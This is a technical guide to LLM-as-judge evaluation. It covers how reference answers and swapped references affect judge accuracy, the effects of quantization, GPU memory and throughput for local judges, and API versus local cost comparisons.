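With a reference answer, the judge only has to compare answers rather than know the correct one, and some prompts restrict it to that comparison. Under the prompt in *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for grading against references, the judge is supposed to check only whether the final results agree, ignoring mistakes in the working and not verifying the answer itself.

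A judge still needs some skill to compare an answer with a reference, since it has to recognize that 0.5 and 1/2 are the same number. But small models trail large ones by less in reading than in stored knowledge, so a reference should help small models most. That would also explain why mid-sized judges did as well as much larger ones in *Judge's Verdict*, which gave every judge a reference.

### The gain by judge size

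*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a reference answer helped 11 open-weight judges. Each judge chose the better response in each pair, across five human-labelled sets, with and without a reference written by GPT-4o. The table shows how often the judges agreed with the human labels.

| Judge | Without reference | With reference | Gain |
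|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 61.2% | 69.6% | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.5% | 77.4% | 2.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 72.3% | 77.5% | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8% | 79.4% | 7.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | 77.3% | 79.5% | 2.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.8% | 85.7% | 4.9 |
| Mistral Nemo (12B) | 63.7% | 73.2% | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83.3% | 82.4% | −0.9 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 80.1% | 84.9% | 4.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.6% | 85.9% | 0.3 |
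| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.4% | 84.6% | 1.2 |

With a reference answer, the six judges with 9 billion parameters or fewer gained 5.2 points on average, the two largest gained less than one point, and Gemma-2-9B did as well as Llama-3.1-70B. A judge's performance without a reference predicts its gain better than its size does, since the 12B Mistral Nemo was one of the worst judges without a reference and gained the most.

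The prompt also needs to tell the judge how to use the reference. An older prompt that only added a reference raised average accuracy by 1.7 points, from 72.3% to 74.0%. Shi and colleagues' prompt, which tells the judge to check facts against the reference and see how closely each response matches it, raised accuracy by 5.4 points over a similar prompt without a reference.

Those labels record preferences, so a reference is only one example of a good response. References help much more when there is a single correct answer. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested 14 decision models, which return probabilities for fixed questions without writing text. On JudgeBench, a reference written by GPT-5.6 raised the accuracy of the weakest model, Kev-4B, from 66.6% to 88.0%. The strongest, d1-ultra, rose from 84.6% to 93.4%, so the gap between them shrank from 18 points to about 5. Qwen3.5-4B,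 a general model of the same size as Kev-4B, reached 84.0% without a reference, but only by reasoning for about two minutes per judgment.

A reference can make a judge less accurate when many different answers would be acceptable. On RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four responses to a wide range of requests, Kev-4B gained 11 points from a reference, but d1-ultra lost almost 8. Kumar and colleagues found a similar limit when their judge checked summaries for errors. Its balanced accuracy was 0.769 with the original article but 0.552 with a correct reference summary instead, no better than with neither (0.565), because the judge flagged true sentences that the reference summary didn't contain. On questions with one right answer, a reference raised balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919. For summaries, advice or creative writing, the source text or a rubric is usually more helpful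 than a reference answer.

### Swapping the reference

A reference helps only if the judge follows it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges do this by replacing correct references with wrong ones. They took about 3,450 questions from four datasets: NQ-Open (questions people typed into Google), PopQA (facts about people and things), SciQ (school science) and FreshQA (facts that change at different speeds). Each question had two references, the original and a swapped one, and two responses, one matching each reference.

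One question asks who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup. The original reference is Gianluigi Buffon and a swapped one is Jens Lehmann. A judge that follows the reference should give these verdicts:

| | Response says Buffon | Response says Lehmann |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: Buffon | correct | incorrect |
| Reference: Lehmann | incorrect | correct |

The measure is the loss of accuracy caused by the swap:

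loss = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references

Lehmann is a plausible swap, a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5. A random swap is an answer of the same type taken from another question in the dataset. For the goalkeeper question, the random swap was Joyce John II, who was not a footballer. Lee and colleagues kept only swaps that contradicted what the judge models had learned.

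They tested 13 judges. The table gives losses in percentage points, averaged over the four datasets. The last two columns show how often each judge accepted NQ-Open responses that matched the swapped reference. The correct rate is 100%, because a judge following the reference should accept all of them.

| Judge | Loss, random | Loss, plausible | Match accepted, random | Match accepted, plausible |
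|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.4 | 4.3 | 57% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26.6 | 4.5 | 45% | 94% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33.2 | 4.6 | 54% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.1 | 4.6 | 50% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 28.8 | 5.3 | 58% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 26.3 | 5.8 | 75% | 99% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25.8 | 5.4 | 54% | 94% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.9 | 7.0 | 51% | 96% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 17.1 | 3.1 | 96% | 99% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 6.7 | 1.4 | 98% | 99% |
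| GPT-4o | 36.5 | 13.6 | 27% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26.5 | 9.4 | 50% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 99% | 100% |

Among the judges that don't reason before answering, size had no consistent effect on the loss from random swaps. The loss was smaller for Llama-3.1-70B than for the 8B model, larger for Qwen3-30B than for the 4B model, and almost the same for Qwen2.5-7B and 72B. Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem is a fundamental limitation of current judges.

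The results for reasoning models don't support such a broad conclusion. GPT-5 lost only 2 points. Qwen3-30B lost 29.9 points in its ordinary version and 6.7 in its reasoning version. Among the reasoning versions, the larger model did much better. GPT-5 wrote the plausible swaps, but that can't explain its small loss on the random swaps.

Judges also failed in different ways. With random swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o accepted only 14% of the responses that matched the swapped reference and about 15% of those that gave the original answer. It seemed to require a response to agree with both the reference and its own knowledge, which makes scores too low. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B accepted 93% of the matching responses but also 76% of the original answers. It seemed to accept a response that agreed with either one, which makes scores too high.

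The plausible swaps are the better guide to ordinary use because real conflicts usually involve a believable answer, such as a new record holder. A judge that sees a reference naming Joyce John II as the best goalkeeper at a World Cup has good reason to suspect a mistake in the data, even if it has been told to follow the reference. With plausible swaps, most open-weight judges lost 4 to 7 points and still accepted nearly all matching responses on NQ-Open. A judge with a small loss can still be inaccurate. On SciQ with plausible swaps, Llama-3.1-8B lost only 9 points, but it was right just 73% of the time even with the original references.

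### Evidence that stored knowledge is the cause

To check whether judges do badly with swapped references simply because they follow instructions poorly, Lee and colleagues had each judge answer the questions itself. When a judge's answer differed from the dataset's reference, they used that answer as the swapped reference. GPT-4o's answer, for example, differed on 327 NQ-Open questions. With these references, the loss in performance almost disappeared for all the judges. Lee and colleagues conclude that judges can follow the procedure but override references that conflict with their stored knowledge.

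The control shows that swapping a reference barely affects accuracy in itself, since accuracy was nearly the same with the original and swapped references. This is puzzling, because on these questions the original reference contradicts the judge's answer. If judges overrode every reference they disagreed with, they should have been less accurate with the originals.

The likely explanation is that judges override a reference only when they are confident it is wrong. They were probably less confident in their own answers here, since they had mostly got these questions wrong. Some of the disagreements were also slight, such as "separationism" versus "secularism" as the word for separating church and state. Plausibility may account for part of the difference too, because a judge's own answer is nearly always a sensible reply to the question, unlike many random swaps.

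Other results suggest that confidence matters. Judges lost more accuracy when the swapped reference named a famous person, such as Elizabeth II, than when it named an obscure one. A judge can be confident that Elizabeth II was never a goalkeeper. Losses were also larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, about which a judge has reason to be less confident.

Lee and colleagues also read 50 explanations from cases where asking GPT-4o to reason turned a right verdict into a wrong one. GPT-4o used outside knowledge in all 50. In one, the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and both the swapped reference and the response said Bing Russell. GPT-4o failed the response and gave Shere Khan as the right answer.

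### Whether stronger models override references more

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, suggest that the problem may be worse in the most advanced models, because they have more knowledge that can conflict with the reference answer. Their main experiments tested how models answer questions when a passage in the prompt contradicts what the model knows. The only judge they tested was GPT-4o, on 50 responses. Its Cohen's kappa with human raters was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the two raters.

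With so few responses, that difference is small. If chance agreement were 40%, it would amount to about three verdicts. The printed example doesn't clearly show a conflict with the reference either. The question was whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the reference was "Yes". The response agreed, but it also repeated advice from the passage to polish the tooth with sandpaper and apply motor oil. GPT-4o failed the response because the advice was dangerous. In doing so it ignored its instructions, but it probably didn't disagree with the reference.

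The case against stronger models rests on GPT-5.2, which Sun and colleagues tested only on answering questions. When they told it to ignore a passage and answer from memory, its accuracy was 89.2% if the passage agreed with its knowledge and 33.7% if the passage was plausible but disagreed. A judge that relied on the text in this way would follow a reference too readily, which is the opposite of the failure they warn about.

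In another test by Sun and colleagues, which is closer to judging, models had to answer only from a given passage. GPT-5.2 did about 31 points worse when the passage contradicted its knowledge in an implausible way. Sun and colleagues call this the largest drop of the six models, but their detailed results show a larger one for Qwen2.5-14B, from 87.4% to 41.6%. The best direct evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who found that GPT-5 lost less accuracy as a judge than any other model. GPT-4o lost more than every open-weight model, so extra knowledge may well hurt a judge that doesn't reason, but there is little sign that it hurts the newest reasoning models.

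### A correct answer marked wrong

Suppose a judge's training data ends in 2024, and a test set written in mid-2025 includes the question "Who is the chancellor of Germany?" The reference answer is Friedrich Merz, who took office in May 2025, and a model with web access gives the same answer. The judge only has to compare the two names. But its training data lists Olaf Scholz as chancellor, so it may treat both the reference and the response as wrong and mark the response incorrect.

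Lee and colleagues' FreshQA results give a rough idea of the effect on a model's score. With plausible swaps, GPT-4o accepted 80% of the responses that matched the reference, and wrongly accepted fewer than 1% of those that gave the original answer. Suppose 20 of 100 questions have answers that changed after the judge's training ended. A model that gets all 20 right would lose about four points, and its lead over a model that gives the outdated answer every time would shrink from 20 points to about 16. With Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, the lead would be about 19. A judge with outdated knowledge therefore penalizes a model for being up to date, which is a serious problem when testing web search or a newly trained model.

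### References that omit correct answers

A judge can also follow the reference and still be wrong, because the reference is incomplete or out of date. The people who labeled the 400 trivia answers for Feng and colleagues didn't see the references. From those labels, Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers the dataset had marked incorrect were factually right, but only about 4% of those it had marked correct were wrong.

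For a question about the largest city in Ohio, the reference list gives Cleveland, which Columbus overtook long ago, so a judge given only the list marked "Columbus" wrong. It also marked "Melbourne" wrong as the place in Australia that the comic character Dame Edna Everage comes from, because the list named only Moonee Ponds, a suburb of Melbourne. Overall, the three LLM judges given only the references withheld 16% to 20% of the credit due to correct answers, but gave only 3% to 7% credit to wrong ones.

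These errors can lead to bad decisions because nearly all of them go in one direction. In a smaller pilot study, Feng and colleagues used exact matching, a stricter method that requires a response to repeat the reference's wording, and it rejected 42% of the correct answers. They then used those labels to choose rules for adjusting a model's stated confidence. The adjusted confidence looked better than the original under those labels but was worse when people graded the answers. If a system showed only answers with at least 80% confidence, the rules would have hidden 57 more correct answers in every 100, and only 8 more wrong ones.

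In the Ohio case, a judge that overrode the reference would have been right. Making a judge follow references more strictly prevents it from wrongly overriding good ones, but causes more errors when the reference is incomplete or out of date. When references are complete and current, few methods do better than a simple comparison. On answers the dataset had marked correct, a plain correct-or-incorrect judge made fewer errors than FactForm, Feng and colleagues' retrieval-based grader.

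### Prompts, variants and swapped tests

One remedy is to tell the judge that the reference may differ from what it learned in training and that it must grade by the reference alone. Lee and colleagues tried this and several other prompts on GPT-4o. The table shows the average loss over the four datasets.

| Prompt | Loss, random swaps | Loss, plausible swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.5 | 13.6 |
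| Use only the reference | 24.2 | 12.3 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 34.2 | 16.0 |
| Reason before the verdict | 39.3 | 7.6 |
| Majority vote over several reasoned verdicts | 41.1 | 5.7 |

The strict instruction helped most with random swaps but barely changed the result for plausible ones. Reasoning nearly halved the loss from plausible swaps, perhaps because it let GPT-4o compare the two answers. Lee and colleagues didn't test the strict instruction and reasoning together, but the combination is easy to try. If neither works, a reasoning model is likely to help more than a larger model that doesn't reason.

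An evaluator can make references more complete by listing every acceptable variant, including other names, units and levels of detail ("Moonee Ponds" or "Melbourne"), and giving a date for any fact that may change. Having a person check the answers the judge rejected is a good way to find missing variants. At the rates Feng and colleagues found, checking 100 rejected answers would reveal about 30 mistakes, compared with about four in 100 accepted answers.

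It also helps to keep the comparison separate from the fact-check. The prompt can first ask for a verdict based only on the reference, then ask whether the reference looks wrong or outdated. If it does, the grade stays the same, but a person reviews the question. Columbus would still fail at first, but the reviewer would then correct the reference.

The judge's test set should include swapped references. About 100 questions that the judge can answer correctly are enough for a first look, each with a plausible wrong reference and the four pairings of reference and response described above. Responses that the judge rejects despite matching the reference are worth counting separately from original answers that it accepts despite a swapped reference. Some questions should also have answers that changed after the judge's training ended, since invented swaps may not show how the judge treats a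 fact that used to be true.

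## The hardware a local judge needs

Whether a judge can run on a given machine usually depends on memory. A graphics processor (GPU) has to hold the model's weights and a record of the text the model is judging, and it needs about a tenth of its memory as working space. If these don't fit, the user needs a smaller judge, fewer bits per parameter or more GPUs.

### Memory for the weights

The weights take up

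memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Developers release most open models at 16 bits per parameter. Quantizing a model to 8 bits halves the memory it needs, and 4 bits cuts it to a quarter.

| Judge | Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9B | 18 GB | 9 GB | 4.5 GB |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27B | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| gpt-oss-120B | 116.8B | 234 GB | 117 GB | 58 GB |
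| Qwen3.5-397B | 397B | 794 GB | 397 GB | 199 GB |
| Kimi-K3 | 2.8T | 5.6 TB | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB |

Even at 4 bits, Kimi-K3 would need 18 GPUs of 80 GB for its weights alone.

4-bit models are somewhat larger than the formula predicts. Most 4-bit formats also store a scaling factor for each small group of parameters, which brings the total to about 4.5 bits per parameter, and many keep some layers at higher precision. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), a study of models that run on a single 24 GB GPU, the 4-bit version of Qwen3.5-9B needed roughly 6.5 GB instead of 4.5 GB. At 4.5 bits per parameter, a 27B model takes about 15 GB, so it still fits on a 24 GB card.

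### Memory for the text being judged

For every token a model reads or writes, each attention layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the model consults when it processes later tokens. The server keeps them in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The cache takes up

cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens × parallel requests

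The number and size of the key-value heads are fixed for each model, and developers publish them with the weights. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128. At 2 bytes per number, its key-value cache takes 2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 262,144 bytes, or about 0.26 MB, per token. The first 2 in the calculation accounts for storing both a key and a value.

| Judge | Cache per token | One 2,000-token judgment | 32 such judgments at once | One 30,000-token transcript |
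|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 MB | 0.3 GB | 9 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.26 MB | 0.5 GB | 17 GB | 7.9 GB |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.33 MB | 0.7 GB | 21 GB | 9.8 GB |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.04 MB | 0.07 GB | 2.4 GB | 1.1 GB |

The cache is small for a question and two ordinary answers, but it becomes a problem when the judge reads long transcripts of an AI agent's work. With Qwen3-32B, the cache for twenty 30,000-token transcripts processed at once would need 157 GB, more than twice the size of the model's 16-bit weights. The server can process fewer transcripts at a time, which takes longer but doesn't change the verdicts much, or store the cache in 8 bits, which halves its size.

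The size of the cache depends more on the design of the attention layers than on the number of parameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has the most parameters in the table but by far the smallest cache, partly because half its layers attend to only the last 128 tokens. For judging long transcripts, cache size therefore matters as well as the size of the weights.

### Mixture-of-experts judges

A mixture-of-experts model uses different parameters for different tokens. In gpt-oss-120B, each layer has 128 experts (blocks of parameters) and uses four per token. If the choices were random, 64 tokens would use about 87% of a layer's experts. The server therefore has to keep all the experts in fast memory, because loading them from disk as needed would be far too slow.

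A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. gpt-oss-120B has 5.1 billion active parameters, so it needs about 10 billion operations per token, while a dense 27B model, which uses all its parameters for every token, needs 54 billion. At 4 bits, gpt-oss-120B takes over four times as much memory as the 27B model but does less than a fifth of the arithmetic. Only the 27B model fits on a single 24 GB card, but gpt-oss-120B suits a user who has enough memory and many items to judge.

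An 80 GB H100 is just large enough for gpt-oss-120B. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Wang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) used the model to judge each step of a search agent during training and ran it on a dedicated GPU. Training took 11.7 hours on five GPUs, compared with 8.8 hours on four GPUs without a judge, which the paper describes as a 33% increase in time. When the extra GPU is included, the total rose by 66%, from 35 to 59 GPU-hours.

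### What quantization does to a judge's verdicts

Quantization rounds a judge's weights, which can change its verdicts. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) ran the same judges on 2,985 RewardBench pairs at 16 bits and with several 4-bit methods. These included simple rounding, which moves each weight to the nearest of a few evenly spaced values, and NF4, which spaces the values to match how weights are usually distributed. The table shows two judges' accuracy against the benchmark's labels.

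| Judge | Accuracy at 16 bits | 4-bit method | Change in accuracy | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.0% | NF4 | −0.8 points | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.0% | simple rounding | +0.1 points | 6.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 72.6% | NF4 | −0.9 points | 7.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 72.6% | simple rounding | −2.4 points | 8.0% |

With simple rounding, one in 16 of Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts changed, but its accuracy hardly moved because 94 pairs went from right to wrong and 96 from wrong to right. These changes matter most when the verdicts are used one at a time, or when a project switches precision halfway through.

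Quantization changed more verdicts in smaller judges. Qwen2.5-3B changed 17% of its verdicts with NF4 and 38% with simple rounding. Shewale and colleagues also tested reward models, which score each response without writing a verdict. With NF4, the share of changed decisions fell from 6.8% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 1.2% for one with 8 billion. They argue that quantization adds a roughly random error to the judge's preference, which reverses it only if the judge rated the two responses almost equally. The larger reward models had fewer close calls. Decisions on harder pairs also changed more often, and a reward model with 1 billion parameters changed 12% to 13% of its decisions on adversarial pairs.

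The changes don't all go in one direction, so a user can't assume that a quantized judge will be a little stricter or a little more lenient. When the judges compared correct mathematical solutions with persuasive wrong ones, NF4 raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B chose the wrong solution from 4.9% to 5.9% but lowered Mistral 7B's rate from 10.7% to 9.0%.

Two models labelled "4-bit" may also behave differently. The popular library bitsandbytes uses a format called FP4 unless the user asks for NF4, and FP4 changed more decisions than NF4 in every reward model that Shewale and colleagues tested. More elaborate methods aren't always safer. GPTQ, which uses sample texts to adjust its rounding, changed 9.2% of one reward model's decisions, compared with 7.0% for simple rounding.

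These models all have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and there appear to be no comparable measurements for judges with 27 billion or more. The trend among the reward models suggests that larger judges change fewer verdicts, but that is an extrapolation. The judges also gave their verdicts without reasoning first. A judge that reasons first might be more sensitive to quantization, because one changed word can change everything after it. The results also don't cover an 8-bit or 4-bit cache, since the tests quantized only the weights.

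Some studies use quantized judges without measuring how quantization affects their judgments. In *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026), an 8-bit Qwen3.5 judge with 35 billion parameters matched human labels on about 81% of 100 items. This shows that an 8-bit judge can be useful, but not how it compares with the 16-bit version.

With a fixed amount of memory, the choice is often between a larger judge at 4 bits and a smaller one at 16. A 27B model at 4 bits takes about as much memory as an 8B model at 16 bits. The 27B model is probably the better choice, because NF4 lowered the scores of the two 7B judges by less than one point, while Qwen3.5 27B scored about four points higher as a judge than the 9B version. These figures come from different tests, so it is worth trying both judges on your own items.

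A few hundred items are enough to see how much quantization matters for a particular task. The user runs the 16-bit and quantized versions of the judge on the same items and counts the changed verdicts. If 5% of 300 verdicts change, the margin of error is about 2.5 points. Someone whose machine can't hold the 16-bit version can rent a larger GPU for an hour. Using a hosted version for the comparison is riskier, because hosting companies may serve the same model at different precisions. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) therefore fixes the provider as well as the model version and records which provider answered each call.

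Lower precision always saves memory but doesn't always make the arithmetic faster. An H100 can calculate directly with 8-bit numbers, and the newer B200 can also use 4-bit numbers. Older cards have to convert the weights back to 16 bits before using them.

### Long prompts, short verdicts and batches

A model can read all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, but it writes its answer one token at a time. For every token it writes, the GPU has to load the active weights from memory. An H100 can load at most about 3.35 TB per second, so a dense 27B judge at 8 bits can write no more than about 124 tokens per second for a single request. If the server handles 25 requests as a batch, it loads the weights once to write a token for each request.

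The table gives best-case estimates of GPU time per judgment for that judge on one H100. They assume a 1,500-token prompt, a cache like Qwen3-32B's, and 500 trillion operations per second, about half the chip's 16-bit peak.

| What the judge writes | One request at a time | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| A 5-token verdict | 0.20 seconds | 0.16 seconds |
| A 200-token explanation | 1.8 seconds | 0.25 seconds |
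| 5,000 tokens of reasoning | 40 seconds | 3.3 seconds |

Batching helps much more when a judge writes an explanation than when it returns only a verdict. A verdict-only judge spends most of its time processing its input, which a GPU does efficiently even for one request. Judging suits batches because the items are usually all available at the start and nobody is waiting for any single verdict, so the server can keep the batch full. Serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang form the batches automatically, but the user has to send many requests at once. A script that waits for each verdict before sending the next item gets the times in the middle column.

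A judge that writes out its reasoning spends nearly all its time generating text, and its cache keeps growing until it finishes. An 80 GB card running a 27B judge at 8 bits has room for about 114 judgments of 1,500 tokens at once, but only 26 of 6,500 tokens.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning and non-reasoning Qwen3 judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on accuracy and the number of arithmetic operations. Counting operations understates how much time reasoning adds. In the example above, 5,000 tokens of reasoning multiply the number of operations by about 4, but the time per judgment by about 20 with batching and 200 without it. A small reasoning judge can therefore be slower than a large one that answers immediately, as with the Qwen3.5-4B judge that took about two minutes per judgment in Subramanian's test.

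### Reusing the shared part of the prompt

Most judging prompts start with the same instructions, rubric and examples. With prefix caching, the server processes this shared beginning once, stores its attention keys and values, and reuses them for later requests. If 900 of a prompt's 1,500 tokens are shared, the server processes 60% fewer prompt tokens for each request after the first. Parallel requests can also use the same stored copy, which saves memory.

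The saving depends on the order of the prompt, because the server can reuse tokens only up to the first difference. An item number or timestamp at the top would prevent any reuse. Fixed instructions should come first, then anything that several items share, such as the question and its reference answer, and finally the response being judged. Sending all the responses to one question together makes the shared part more likely to still be in memory. When a judge checks one long transcript against ten criteria in separate calls, the transcript should come before the criterion so that the server processes it once instead of ten times.

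Prefix caching saves less computation when a judge compares each pair of answers in both orders. The server can reuse its work on the instructions and the question, but it has to process both answers again after the swap because each token's keys and values depend on the text before it.

### Runtimes and set-ups in published work

*Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports how long its judges took on several datasets. The H200 GPU has 140 GB of memory, and the much older V100 has 32 GB.

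| Judge | GPU | TL;DR | UniSumEval | MS MARCO | QASPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | H200 | 9 min | 68 min | 136 min | 17 min |
| Gemma 3 27B | H200 | 17 min | 66 min | 477 min | 17 min |
| Phi-4 Reasoning (14B) | H200 | 81 min | 116 min | 579 min | 36 min |
| DeepSeek-R1 | V100 | 76 min | 401 min | 721 min | 18 min |

The paper warns that this comparison is not rigorous and doesn't specify whether the times cover whole datasets. If they cover all 3,200 MS MARCO items, Gemma 3 27B took about 9 seconds per judgment and the 3B Llama model 2.6 seconds. Both are very slow for an H200, so the requests probably ran one at a time or in small batches. Claude 3.7 Sonnet finished the same dataset in 7 minutes through an API, where many requests can run in parallel.

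The prompt, which called for a score on the first line and an explanation after it, probably added to the delay. The explanation couldn't affect a score that was already written, so stopping the model after the first line would have cut most of the output without changing any scores.

Phi-4 Reasoning took longer than Gemma 3 27B on all four datasets, despite being half the size, presumably because it wrote out its reasoning. The V100 can't have run the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and would need about 336 GB of memory even at 4 bits. The model tested was probably one of the much smaller ones that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs and released under similar names.

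*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) used a far larger set-up for its judges, which graded search results. The main judge was Qwen3.5-397B in a 4-bit format on eight B200 GPUs. Two B200s, at about 180 GB each, could have held the weights, but eight were probably used because of the amount of work. Each query needed 316 calls of ten documents each, and two of the test collections had about 2,000 queries, which makes about 640,000 calls. Schmidt and colleagues also ran gpt-oss-120B on a server of eight GPUs, although the model fits on one GPU.

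For another collection, Schmidt and colleagues used Qwen3.6-27B at 8 bits. When they recalculated the results with half of the model's judgments, the ranking of 18 search systems barely changed (a Kendall's tau of 0.987 with the full ranking). If an evaluation is too slow, a smaller sample is worth trying before adding GPUs.

Reasoning was a large part of the load there too. Estimated reasoning tokens for 54 of the 97 queries made up 34.7% of the whole run's token cost. Those 54 queries accounted for about 58% of the calls, so reasoning was probably more than half of their token cost, even though every prompt contained ten documents.

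### Which judges fit on which machines

The table below applies the formulas to common machines. It counts 4-bit weights at 4.5 bits per parameter, except for Qwen3.5-9B, which uses the reported 6.5 GB. It reserves a tenth of a GPU's memory as working space, or a quarter on computers whose processor and graphics chip share memory, since the operating system needs some of it. The last column gives the total number of tokens across all parallel requests. It assumes 0.26 MB per token, the figure for Qwen3-32B, except for gpt-oss-120B, which uses 0.037 MB. Many recent models need less than 0.26 MB per token, so the other rows probably understate this total.

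A judge that fits in memory can still be slow. A laptop may need several seconds just to process a 1,500-token prompt with a 9B model, so a thousand judgments could take over an hour. That is fast enough for testing prompts and small evaluations. A model split across several GPUs needs fast connections between them, and the three-server set-up in the last row also needs fast connections between the servers.

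| Machine | Judge | Precision | Weights | Left for context | Tokens of context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, 16 GB shared | Qwen3.5-9B | 4-bit | 6.5 GB | 5.5 GB | 21,000 |
| One 24 GB GPU | Qwen3.5-27B | 4-bit | 15 GB | 6 GB | 24,000 |
| One 24 GB GPU | Gemma-4-31B | 4-bit | 17 GB | 4 GB | 16,000 |
| Laptop or desktop, 128 GB shared | gpt-oss-120B | 4-bit | 66 GB | 30 GB | 820,000 |
| One 80 GB GPU | Qwen3.5-27B | 16-bit | 54 GB | 18 GB | 69,000 |
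| One 80 GB GPU | Qwen3.5-27B | 8-bit | 27 GB | 45 GB | 170,000 |
| One 80 GB GPU | gpt-oss-120B | 4-bit | 66 GB | 6 GB | 170,000 |
| Eight 80 GB GPUs | Qwen3.5-397B | 8-bit | 397 GB | 179 GB | 680,000 |
| Eight B200 GPUs | Qwen3.5-397B | 4-bit | 223 GB | 1,073 GB | 4.1 million |
| Three servers, each with eight 80 GB GPUs | Kimi-K3 | 4-bit | 1,575 GB | 153 GB | 580,000 |

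## What judging costs: API fees against local GPUs

An API charges for each token, while a GPU costs the same per hour whether or not it is in use. APIs are therefore cheaper for small jobs, and local judges are cheaper for very large ones. The job size at which a local judge becomes cheaper depends mostly on which API model it would replace.

### Two formulas and the break-even point

API providers set one price for input tokens (the prompt) and a higher one for output tokens (whatever the judge writes, including its reasoning). With prices per million tokens,

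API cost per judgment = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) / 1,000,000

For a local judge,

local cost per judgment = price per GPU-hour × number of GPUs / (judgments per hour at full load × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of paid GPU time in which the GPU is doing useful work.

Suppose an API charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If the prompt has 1,500 tokens and the judge writes 300, input and output cost $0.003 each, so 1,000 judgments cost $6. A GPU that rents for $2 an hour and makes two judgments a second can make 7,200 an hour. At that rate, 1,000 judgments cost $0.28 if the GPU is never idle and $5.56 at 5% utilisation. Judging every pair in both orders doubles the cost of either option.

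Two judgments a second is a reasonable assumption for a 27B judge running at 8 bits on an H100. In the best case, a judgment of this length would take about 0.3 seconds.

Setting the two costs equal gives the break-even utilisation:

GPU price × number of GPUs / (judgments per hour × API cost per judgment) = 2 / (7,200 × 0.006) = 4.6%

The $2 that rents the GPU for an hour buys 333 judgments from the API, so the GPU is cheaper if it makes more than 333 judgments per rented hour. If it is rented around the clock, it has to make more than 8,000 a day.

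Setting up a local judge also takes staff time, which the user pays for once. The number of judgments needed to recover it is

set-up cost / (API cost per judgment − local cost per judgment)

If set-up takes two days at $600 a day, the local judge has to make about 210,000 judgments to pay for itself, even on a fully used GPU.

### The comparison at current prices

The example uses the $2 and $10 prices of GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released in November 2026 as its model for everyday work, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Sol* listing. GPT-6.2 Astra costs four times as much. OpenAI's cheapest current line is GPT-6 Luna, priced at $0.10 and $0.50 in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*.

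GPU prices vary by model and supplier. *Our Own Jev* (2026) assumes $1.25 an hour for an A100, an older card, while another recent study assumes $4 an hour for an H200. The table therefore gives the break-even utilisation for a GPU at $2 and at $4 an hour, assuming two judgments a second in both cases. The Qwen3 rows give September 2026 prices for open-weight models hosted on Amazon Bedrock.

| API judge | Input, output price | 1,000 judgments | Break-even, $2 GPU | Break-even, $4 GPU |
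|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8, $40 | $24.00 | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2, $10 | $6.00 | 4.6% | 9.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, batch | $1, $5 | $3.00 | 9.3% | 19% |
| Qwen3-235B, hosted | $0.22, $0.88 | $0.59 | 47% | 94% |
| Qwen3-32B, hosted | $0.15, $0.60 | $0.41 | 69% | never |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10, $0.50 | $0.30 | 93% | never |

A local judge is cheaper than Sol or Astra even if its GPU is idle 90% of the time, but it is hardly ever cheaper than Luna. The useful comparison is therefore with the cheapest API model that judges the task well enough. Finding that model requires testing Luna and Sol on the same human labels as the local judge.

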